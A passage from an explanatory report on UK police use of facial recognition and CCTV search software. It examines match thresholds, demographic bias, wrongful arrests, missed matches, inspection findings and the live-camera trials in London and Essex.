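Forces objected that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, 56% of searches produced a potential match before the threshold was raised, and 14% did afterwards. The documents record that the higher threshold made the search much less biased but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

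Biometric Update's account of a later inspection gives slightly different dates, with the council telling chief constables about the stricter setting in November 2024 and relaxing it later that month. The two versions agree if the council made its decision in October and announced it in November, and in both the stricter setting was brief.

The public learned about the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's test. A week later, Wilding and Boffey reported the reversal. The Home Office and the council refused to tell them which threshold police were using, so outsiders cannot know which column of the laboratory's results is closest to police practice.

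### What the fall from 56% to 14% means

The stricter setting reduced the number of potential matches by three-quarters, according to the council's figures, but the figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. It is also unclear whether a "potential match" is any face above the threshold or only one that an operator has accepted. Either definition can include wrong matches, since the search may return only innocent people and an operator may accept the wrong face.

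Two invented cases show how little the percentages reveal. Each consists of 1,000 searches, and both fit the council's figures exactly.

| | Few culprits in the database | Many culprits in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Culprits in the database | 150 | 600 |
| Looser setting: culprit found | 145 | 500 |
| Looser setting: only innocent people returned | 415 | 60 |
| Searches with a potential match | 560 (56%) | 560 (56%) |
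| Stricter setting: culprit found | 135 | 138 |
| Stricter setting: only innocent people returned | 5 | 2 |
| Searches with a potential match | 140 (14%) | 140 (14%) |

In the first case, the stricter setting loses 10 culprits and prevents 410 lists that contain only innocent people, so reversing it would be hard to defend. In the second case, it loses 362 culprits and prevents 58 such lists, so the forces' complaint would be justified.

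The laboratory's results point towards the first case. Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting made the software miss only about 8 more of every 100 people who were in the database. But police images are worse than the laboratory's, so heavier losses are plausible. According to Biometric Update, the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches. This rules out the possibility that only one of them fell, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each.

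Police could answer much of this question from their own files. They could run a sample of old probe images at both thresholds and select the searches in which only the looser one returned a candidate. For each search, an investigator would record whether evidence unrelated to the face had later confirmed the candidate, cleared them or done neither. Police could then see how many of the lost leads were useful, broken down by sex, age and ethnicity.

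To find culprits whom both settings missed, police would need cases that they had solved in some other way. Figures in the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) suggest where to find them. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded a unit of officers with an exceptional memory for faces, obtained the figures through a freedom of information request. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software identified 2,126 and people identified 8,305.

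Neville uses the figures to argue for spending more on staff, but they could also be used to test the software. Some of the 8,305 people must already have had a custody photograph when police received the image. If police searched for them at the time and the search returned nothing, it missed them. If police did not search then, they could do so now. A picture that a colleague can recognise is probably clearer than average, so the software would miss more people in the unsolved cases than in these.

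### The argument over the reversal

Police treat a match as a lead, and a wrong lead does little harm if somebody discards it in time. In a murder investigation, an hour ruling out an innocent man may be worth spending for a chance of finding the killer. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process" and that officers took no further action without a careful review. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that existing training and working practices protect the public from the bias.

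This defence depends on the people who check the lists. A looser threshold gives them more lookalikes to reject, and the review staff in the Australian passport experiment judged only about half of such lists correctly. British operators may do better, but the Home Office's statements give no measurement of their accuracy, and the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software.

Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The fall from 56% to 14% cannot settle this question, because most of the lost matches might have been correct. But the forces also could not conclude from it that the search had become worse at finding culprits. They knew they had fewer names to investigate, and they restored a setting with a known bias without figures on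 how many of the missing names were right.

The regulators objected mainly to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said meaningful oversight needs transparency and prompt publication of research.

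The Home Office and the police chiefs later told the ICO that they were responding with more training, reports to oversight bodies, equality assessments and a replacement algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Training and reports can help operators reject wrong faces, but they do not change how often the software returns those faces.

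### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, according to the police chiefs' documents. Nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

Thames Valley Police's face-search software matched Alvi Choudhury, an innocent 26-year-old, to CCTV footage from a burglary in Milton Keynes. Police arrested him at home in Southampton, about 100 miles away. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, says police held him for nine hours.

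The threshold was the first safeguard that failed to stop the error. A stricter threshold might have kept Choudhury off the list, but it is impossible to know without his score. His age group had the most false positives in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.80. This makes a chance resemblance more likely, but it doesn't prove that the software's bias caused this one.

The operator should then have compared his photograph with the footage and looked for differences. The Home Office relies most on this check, which is also the one a good lookalike is most likely to defeat. The investigating officer was then supposed to review the match, but a second look at the same two pictures could add little.

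Police had a better chance of catching the error when they considered the rest of the evidence. Choudhury lived in Southampton, so they had an obvious reason to ask why he would have been at a burglary in Milton Keynes. The addresses of Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson gave police the same reason for doubt. Officers could have asked Choudhury where he had been, or looked for phone records, travel or anything else that put him in the city, before they went to his door. If they did look, they found nothing that should have outweighed his denial.

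The Home Office's assurance that trained officers carefully review every result does not explain what went wrong here. Either the officers skipped the review or they did it and accepted the wrong man. More staff time might fix the first problem. The second would require a rule, like the one Detroit accepted, that police cannot arrest someone on a face match alone.

Besides Choudhury's case, Big Brother Watch mentions that of a roofer from Harlesden, in north-west London, who was wrongfully arrested and ended up in court.

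### What the inspectors found

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine searches of this kind. HMICFRS published its report a year later. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, its announcement of the report, says the search is a valuable tool when police use it appropriately, but that police must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

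The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence to be followed up, not evidence. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, which quotes the report at length. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, so many matches go to the people least prepared to question them.

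In a small number of cases, officers relied on a result so heavily that it led to "inappropriate investigative action". Some of this may be automation bias, but an investigator who thinks a match is legal proof has misunderstood the rules, which training could correct. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that such training would do less for an officer who knows the rule and still finds the computer's match convincing.

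The Home Office published a survey of database users at the same time. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirements for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. These findings cast doubt on the Home Office's earlier confidence in "established training".

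Only 779 people responded to the survey, or 13% of those eligible. They may have been unusually interested in the subject and so better informed than the rest, or they may have had complaints about their training, so the percentages are a poor guide to all of the roughly 6,000 users. Even so, a third of the respondents is about 260 people with access to the database, regardless of what the other users know. The survey also covered users of the database, and the inspectors found that most of the guidance and training was for its operators. Investigators who only receive the results could well know less.

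Poor images made the problem worse. Auditors found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage. A second face can cause the system to search for the wrong person, as happened in the laboratory until staff intervened.

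The database also still contained custody photographs that police should have deleted under their own rules. Each one increases the chance that a search will return someone who should no longer be in the database.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records. LBC reports the police chiefs' figures on how they did.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
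| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces could show that they had met the requirement. Forces also kept too little information to tell how well the search worked, and generally could not show that it had improved their performance. The inspectors could not be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Because the records were so limited, the inspectors' failure to find such an arrest is weak evidence that none took place.

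The lack of records is also awkward for the inspectorate. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check each investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This would catch culprits nobody had searched for, but it could also lead to omission errors if officers treat a blank result as the last formality before closing a case.

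The 2026 report makes 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy on these searches, and the police and the Home Office should review the audit rules. They should also carry out more assessments of the risks to people's data. The police chiefs should set rules for telling the public about the searches. The College of Policing, which sets training standards, should review the training of database users and make sure new investigators learn about face searches. The inspectors also want the Home Office to consider legislation and require a statutory code of practice. The government announced its own plans for a law and a watchdog the same month.

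The later deadlines fall at the end of 2027. By then the police chiefs should have decided what information forces must record about searches and their outcomes, and the government should have set up independent oversight. The Home Office should also have a new national system in place, with mandatory training for its users.

Most of these measures are meant to stop officers from trusting a wrong match. Teaching investigators to corroborate matches, for instance, directly addresses what happened to Choudhury. The requirement to record outcomes could also help expose missed matches, but only if forces record more than arrests and convictions, since a search that missed the culprit leads to neither. None of the recommendations that Biometric Update describes would make forces check solved cases for such misses.

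### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which did much better than Cognitec's on the same set of pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, it found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent. Of the five thresholds the laboratory compared for the Cognitec software, only one gave no false positives, and it missed 8% of the people it should have found.

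The Home Office's statement that the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias holds within that range. Outside it, the new algorithm also showed differences between groups. At a threshold of 2010, which is too loose, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7727, which is too strict, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Cognitec's algorithm, at its strictest setting, had missed Black men more often than any other group.

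Whether police can stay within the range depends on their database and their images. A larger database raises the lowest threshold that keeps out every stranger, and poor images lower the highest threshold that still finds every culprit. With 16.5 million records and a frame from a shop camera, the first threshold may be higher than the second, and police would again have to choose between returning strangers and missing culprits. This trade-off should be less severe than with the Cognitec software, but the laboratory's test does not measure by how much.

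In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to come into use in 2026. By November 2026 it planned to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

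## Live facial recognition in London and Essex

In a live deployment, officers have to decide whether to stop a person before they walk out of sight, whereas an operator who searches custody photographs after a crime can take time over the result. Researchers who watched the Metropolitan Police make these live decisions in London found that officers leaned towards stopping people. In Essex, two research teams measured how many wanted people the software misses, with widely different results.

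### From alert to street stop

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in London between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the steps the force planned. When a passing face scored at least 0.55 against a watchlist image, the software sent both pictures to operators in a control room, often in a van. The operators judged "on the balance of probability" whether the pictures showed the same person. If they thought so, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who found the person and asked for a name. Most people showed an identity document. If someone did not, officers could scan their fingerprints on the spot, and they could arrest a person who refused and check their identity at a police station.

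The operators' check can prevent an innocent person from being stopped. The identity check happens only after the person has been stopped, but it can still prevent an arrest. Both checks begin with an alert, so neither can find a wanted person whom the software has missed.

### Eight confirmed matches in 42 alerts

Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a specialist in human rights law, watched the last six of the ten trial deployments, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The software raised 42 alerts that they could analyse.

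| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Eight of the 42 matches (19%) were confirmed, which news reports turned into an error rate of 81%. That overstates what Fussey and Murray established, because nobody checked the identities of the people in the first two rows. Officers stopped 22 people, and 14 of them (64%) were the wrong person. The journalist Tony Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force attacked the findings. The force had earlier declined a chance to reply to a draft.

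Much of the error came from the low threshold. Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford. Seven scored 0.61 or more, and officers confirmed six of those as correct. Of the 30 that scored lower, officers confirmed two as correct and nine as wrong. In the rest, they rejected the alert or lost the suspect. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two of the eight wanted people. The sample is small and comes from software and settings used in 2018 and 2019, so it can't be used to estimate error rates today.

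### The presumption to intervene

Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, but only one was correct. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment that Fussey and Murray watched, and went on to reject 16 of the remaining 35.

At briefings, senior staff told officers never to treat an alert as proof. But at one early briefing, an officer said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray point out that such praise could weaken the instruction, and they heard less of it at later deployments.

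Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning police tended to begin a stop before anyone had finished checking the alert. Operators sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the pictures. Whenever they did, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators eventually decided the match was not credible. At the second Romford deployment, the practice was to intervene whenever the operators disagreed with each other.

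Handheld devices strengthened the presumption. The force gave them to officers on the street partly as a second check on the control room. The devices received each alert when the operators did, and also displayed watchlist images that scored below the threshold. Officers with a device never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. On the last day, street officers made the decisive choice at least five times. Two of the people they stopped were on the watchlist. The control room had already correctly rejected the other three matches.

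Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption as a form of automation bias. Time pressure is another possible cause, because an officer may start looking for a suspect early without being convinced by the match. But time pressure does not easily explain why officers accepted the first seven alerts, since they later rejected nearly half the alerts under similar pressure. Experience of false matches may have made them more sceptical, although the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed.

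The operators sometimes rejected correct matches. In Soho, one officer decided the two pictures showed people of different ages, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who was wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped another wanted person after the control room had rejected the match. If everyone had waited for the operators' decisions and followed them, police would have stopped fewer innocent people but missed two of the eight who were on the watchlist.

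When an operator wrongly dismisses a correct alert, the mistake is hard to find later. Essex Police, for example, count an alert as false if the operator decides that the pictures show different people. If the operator is wrong, the wanted person is not stopped, and the mistake is logged as a false alert by the software.

### How an alert changes suspicion

In a 2021 paper summarised by Computer Weekly, the sociologists Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes examine how an alert affects an officer's judgement before any conversation takes place. Officers who recognise a suspect on the street rely on their own memory and may have grounds for a search. After an alert, a computer has made the first recognition, and the officer is assessing someone already under suspicion. Fussey, Davies and Innes write that the technology has a "framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated".

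Police in England and Wales need reasonable suspicion to detain a person for a search. They may ask anyone questions, but the person need not answer. In a 2025 paper, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, because the match could be false. On that view, refusing to identify oneself after an alert does not justify an arrest.

Fussey, Murray and Amy Stevens recommended to a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police monitor how often officers depart from a computer's suggestion. By that measure, officers in the London trials rejected 16 of 42 alerts. A force would also need to know which rejections were correct, since an officer who rejected alerts at random would seem to be using independent judgement too.

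### Shaun Thompson's stop and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the software matched him to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Computer Weekly reports that they held him for almost 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents.

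Brothers may look alike, which can make them hard for both the software and the operator to tell apart. Thompson's identity documents were a better check because they did not depend on the resemblance. If Computer Weekly's account is right, officers gave the alert more weight than the documents, as automation bias would predict. They may also have thought that only fingerprints could rule out a false document, but that would still have left Thompson to disprove a match that police had no other reason to believe.

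Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security, or where police have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to appear. The judges found that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and authorisation, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

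The ruling does not establish that alerts are accurate or that officers treated Thompson properly. The court examined a policy adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after the stop, and said it was not concerned with the merits of the technology. It also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty. The court described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

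Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, called the judgment important (Police Professional, *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR*, 2026). Starkey reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal was planned (*High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown out*, 2026). London Assembly member Zoë Garbett objects that police use the cameras disproportionately against Black people and mainly make arrests for theft (*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, 2026).

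### Recent false alerts and their denominators

The Home Office credits the cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, but that total doesn't show how many alerts were false. Essex Police publish figures that can be used to calculate a false alert rate. The first row below comes from *Equality impact assessment* by Jennings (2026), a senior officer in the force. The second comes from a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

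| Essex deployments | Number | Faces scanned | Alerts counted as correct | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 76 | 2,586,230 | 350 | 4 | 120 |
| From April 2026 | 22 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 |

In the first period there was one false alert for about every 650,000 faces, which describes the risk to a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was 4 in 354, or about 1%. In the London trials, at least 14 of 42 alerts were false. The software and watchlists were different, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

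The Essex Police website gives a much smaller total of 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments. That would be about 1,400 faces per deployment, but the recent deployments listed on the same page average about 18,000, so the larger total is more plausible.

The perfect record since April also calls for some caution. Police intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts, so they appear to have counted the other 30 as correct without an identity check on the street. The record of one deployment lists no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, possibly because officers stopped the wrong person in the crowd after a correct alert.

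Essex Police blame the four earlier false alerts on poor-quality images and say the system now rejects such images automatically. This should reduce false alerts, but a wanted person cannot trigger an alert if the system has rejected their image.

### Two tests at the same threshold

Essex Police uses software from the Israeli company Corsight and sets its threshold at 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. An early assessment had proposed "0.6 or above". Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of the NEC algorithm used in London, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force commissioned two tests of its own system under different conditions, both with people who had agreed to be on the watchlist.

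| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 401 volunteers, who made 3,988 walks | 188 actors |
| Setting | Recordings from London and Cardiff in 2022 | Police deployments in Chelmsford |
| Processing | Afterwards, on saved video | Live, from marked police vans |
| True positive identification rate | 89.3% | 50.7% |

Suppose 100 people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. At the laboratory's rate, the system raises an alert for 89 and misses 11. At the Cambridge rate, it raises an alert for 51 and misses 49. Police do not stop everyone who triggers an alert. If they intervened as often as Essex officers have since April, they would stop about 74 of the 100 in the first case and 42 in the second.

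The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software in favourable conditions. The watchlist contained custody-style portraits taken the same day, while police often have only old photographs. The days were bright, and two cameras covered the street. The volunteers could wear sunglasses and did not have to look at the camera, but the researchers told them to walk through the designated area and not look down at their phones. A wanted person may look down at a phone, or turn round on seeing a marked van.

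The laboratory's results suggest that neither the weather nor the threshold can easily explain the gap of almost 39 points between the two tests. The detection rate varied only from 84% to 93% across its five recording days, and raising the threshold from 55 to 63 reduced the overall rate by about six points. Something with a larger effect probably changed between the tests.

Live processing is one possible explanation. The laboratory ran the software on saved video, so the software did not have to keep pace with a crowd. A live system may limit the number of faces or frames it processes, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). If it skips the only frame in which someone looks up, even a good algorithm gets no clear image of their face. The cameras also differed, because the laboratory used recordings from London and Cardiff,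 not from the Essex vans.

The software may also have differed. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, while reports on the Cambridge experiment name Corsight but not the version. Without a test of both versions on the same walks, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the software and how much from street conditions.

The laboratory's figure is better for comparing algorithms, because the laboratory can test each one on the same video. The Cambridge figure better shows what Essex Police were missing at the time, because it covers the cameras, vans and live processing as well as the algorithm. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a public explanation of the tests, describes the algorithm as performing "at a high level". That description does not fit a system that misses half the wanted people who pass, even if its alerts are almost always right.

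### Who the system recognises

The Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups. A wanted white person was therefore more likely to pass unnoticed than a wanted Black person. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that false matches were rare, but that four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was a quarter Black. If errors fell on participants at random, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

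The laboratory also found that the detection rate was highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for white men, at 86%. It reported that the differences among its six groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, were not statistically significant. The groups may still have differed, since the gap between Black men and white men alone was about eight points, with a margin of error of about five either way. But comparing only the two most extreme groups exaggerates the evidence, and more Black volunteers took part on the day with the best detection rate. The laboratory's result is compatible with the Cambridge finding but is weaker evidence for it.

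At a threshold of 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts against a watchlist of 180,000. They involved only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man), too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 40, the false positive rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. Lowering the threshold to catch more wanted people could expose Black women to more wrongful stops, especially when the watchlist is large.

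Essex Police say their own assessment of earlier deployments found no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. That assessment cannot test the Cambridge finding, because it covers only people who triggered an alert, while the disparity Cambridge found is among people who should have triggered one and did not. The force also does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot check whether some groups appear less often among the alerts than on the watchlists.

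### The pause and the return to the streets

Essex Police stopped deploying the cameras after 26 August 2025. The public learned why in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit that mentioned risks of inaccuracy and bias. The force told Computer Weekly that it had paused because of the potential bias found in the first study while it worked with the supplier on a software update. It resumed deployments in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55.

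Cambridge had suggested a lower threshold, according to the force's website. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going above 55 because officers might miss dangerous offenders. He also advised against going below 50 unless the case was exceptional. Lowering the threshold to 51 would identify another 1.7 of every 100 people on the watchlist but increase false alarms by 0.23 percentage points, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile.

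That increase in false alarms appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. Essex usually loads about 2,200 images, so by the laboratory's scaling rule the lower threshold would add only one false alert for about every 36,000 faces, or every two recent deployments. With about nine alerts per deployment, it would find only one more wanted person in roughly every six deployments. Taylor's advice is therefore reasonable if the laboratory's detection rates hold in Essex. But if the system really misses half the wanted people who pass, police need to know whether a lower threshold would find more of them, and they can't learn that from the laboratory's video.

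The supplier says it has made improvements to reduce the disparity and is working on more. An updated algorithm may detect more people than either test found, or may create new problems. Police would have to test the installed version again to find out.

### Why the records contain no misses

For each deployment, Essex Police publish the number of faces, alerts, incorrect alerts, interventions and arrests. They do not publish how many wanted people the system missed, and they could not count them from its normal operation. When a wanted person triggers no alert, there is no event to count, and the system deletes their biometric data like anyone else's.

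The 173 alerts since April show how much this hides. Suppose all were correct and each concerned a different person.

| Detection rate | Watchlisted people who walked past | Alerts | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 194 | 173 | 21 |
| 50.7% | 341 | 173 | 168 |

In both cases, police would report 173 alerts and no false matches. Counting arrests would not distinguish the two cases either, because officers arrest only people they have found.

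Essex Police keep CCTV footage for up to 31 days but delete each watchlist within 24 hours. If they kept the watchlist as well, they could rerun the footage at a lower threshold to look for people the live system had missed. But they would have to process the faces of thousands of innocent passers-by a second time, and they would still miss anyone whose face the software could not recognise at all.

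### Planted volunteers

A planted-volunteer test can count missed matches because the organisers know who walked past. They photograph volunteers, add the pictures to the watchlist and send the volunteers through the crowd. If volunteers make 100 walks and the system raises 60 correct alerts, it has missed 40. As in the laboratory's test of the Cognitec software, a second run with the volunteers' pictures left off the watchlist measures false alerts.

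In the 2022 recordings, each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned on every walk. Most volunteers walked through ten times. The real crowd kept passing the cameras, so the software had to handle an ordinary number of faces. Researchers in Berlin had already used volunteer watchlists when Fussey and Murray reviewed the London trials. Fussey and Murray noted that it was unclear whether the Metropolitan Police had considered a simulated trial with volunteers before using the technology on the public.

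Tests like these mainly require people and time. The laboratory's test took five days on the street and produced 34.5 hours of video. An estimated 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras. Staff had to recruit and photograph the volunteers, log the walks and sort the alerts. The Metropolitan Police used a Home Office research grant, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2023). If actors were paid £150 a day, the 188 in Chelmsford would cost about £28,000 for one day, excluding police time and analysis.

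Reusing the recordings makes later tests cheaper, and the laboratory tested the Corsight software on the 2022 video without sending anyone back to the street. But tests on saved video cannot detect a badly placed camera in Essex or a live system that drops frames, so a force still needs to run some tests with people walking past its own equipment.

Twenty volunteers doing ten of those walks each would be enough to tell a system that finds half the wanted people from one that finds 89%. Even if each person's ten walks all gave the same result, a measured rate of about 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. That margin is far too wide for comparing ethnic groups, which is why the laboratory wanted about 400 volunteers.

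A small test can also include harder conditions, such as old photographs, hoods, winter light and people looking at their phones. If the officers on duty do not know who the volunteers are, the organisers can count how many alerts the operators wrongly reject and how many people the street team loses. The volunteers must know that police may stop them, and a supervisor must be able to end the stop before officers take a volunteer to a police station.

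## Searching CCTV footage and seized devices

Missed matches are easier to check for in recorded footage and seized phones than in live camera systems. A live system deletes every face it does not match, so police have to plant volunteers to count the people it misses. Recorded material that the software passes over stays in police storage, where someone can review it later. But officers use the software to avoid viewing that material, and a search that returns ten good clips gives them little reason to look for others it missed.

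### How software shortens footage

CCTV search software, often called object recognition, finds the people, vehicles and other objects in a recording and follows each one from frame to frame. It labels each one, for example as "van" and "blue", and stores the labels in an index. When an officer enters a description, the software shows only the clips with matching labels.

Cumbria Constabulary, in north-west England, uses BriefCam, whose filters include clothing, bags, vehicles, colour, speed, direction and how long someone stays in one place. In a public consultation, Police Scotland (2024) gave "child with red jacket" and "blue van" as example searches. It is testing BriefCam on about 100 cameras in Aberdeen between 14 September and 14 December 2026, with face search switched off.

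Each filter added to a search shortens the list of results but can also exclude the right clip. Suppose an officer searches for a man in a red jacket, with a backpack, walking north, and the software labels each of these four attributes correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the search returns 66% of the clips in which the man appears. Leaving out the backpack raises this to 73%, but the officer then has to review more clips of other people.

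Someone who crosses a town centre passes several cameras, so the software has more than one chance to find them. If errors were independent, the four-label search would miss the man on all three of three cameras only about 4% of the time. But errors are often related, because street lighting that makes a red jacket look brown affects every camera in the street. And if only one camera recorded someone throwing away a knife, the software has only one chance to find that footage.

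The checks that forces describe apply to the clips the software returns. Cumbria's explanation of BriefCam says the system will "provide all results for the user to confirm", and Police Scotland promises that officers will double-check any match. These checks let an officer reject a clip showing the wrong red jacket. But "all results" can only mean everything the software matched to the description, and the officer never sees the rest. Even radiology staff, who could see the whole X-ray, were sometimes less likely to find a cancer that their program had left unmarked.

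### Hours saved and cases solved

Trained police identifiers took an average of 59 minutes to manually review 18 minutes of crowded footage, according to a study cited in the Home Office's *Using CCTV in Police Investigations* (2020). At that rate, reviewing 800 hours of footage would take one officer about 2,600 hours, which is more than a year's work. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* says that an early trial of AI got through 800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case in three hours and led to an early guilty plea. An officer who spent all three hours watching clips at normal speed would have seen less than 0.4% of the footage.

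Suppliers make larger claims. In Police1's *Using AI for good*, Rob Gerber, a former detective who works for the software company Veritone, says that AI can find "every moment" when a person moves between two places, so that detectives review 45 seconds of video instead of 100 hours. That is one second in every 8,000. A detective who watches only those 45 seconds cannot tell whether the AI missed any such moments.

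Police forces also tend to report what the software found and how quickly. Cumbria Constabulary's *CCTV analytical capability is helping police catch criminals and safeguard the vulnerable* describes searching hundreds of hours of footage in a fraction of the usual time. Hong Kong's police credit their Smart View cameras, which use face and number-plate recognition, with helping to solve 2,192 cases and arrest 2,831 people. The Standard's *Smart View helps solve 2,192 crimes and find missing dementia patient* reports that officers found a man in his eighties within 20 minutes by entering his photograph. These results are valuable, but the totals leave out searches in which the software missed someone who was on camera. There is also little to compare the totals with, because little published data measures what CCTV contributes to investigations, according to FCN (2022), a forensic science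 network for British police.

Manual viewing is not necessarily safer. People get tired, lose concentration and miss faces, and an officer with 800 hours of footage will probably never watch most of it. Suppose an officer has time to view a quarter of the footage and notices 80% of the relevant events in that quarter. The officer finds 20% of all the events, far fewer than software that searches all the footage and finds 70%. However, the officer knows that three-quarters of the footage remains unwatched, whereas after a software search the officer may write in the file that police have searched all of it, even though the software missed 30% of the events.

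### Trials that could count missed events

In 2020 the Home Office planned a trial that would have counted misses by a tool that searches CCTV recordings for one person's face. Home Office staff had built the tool but had tested it only with actors and mock scenarios. The Home Office's *Retrospective Assisted Facial Recognition Trial on Historic Criminal Case Data* (2020) describes a draft plan to try it on footage from closed major investigations, with West Midlands Police and Kent Police as partners. Nine investigators who had not worked on the cases would use the tool, and researchers would compare their results with the original officers' viewing logs. The match threshold would start at 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, because lower settings had produced too many false matches.

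The researchers planned to sort the sightings into four categories. "Missed by tool" covered sightings that the original officers had logged but the software did not show. The researchers would review the footage of these to look for common causes. The other three categories covered sightings found by both methods and sightings found only by the tool. A sighting found only by the tool would count as likely to be correct if more than half the participants accepted it. No category covered logged sightings that the software showed but most participants rejected, though the researchers could still have counted these from the participants' individual answers.

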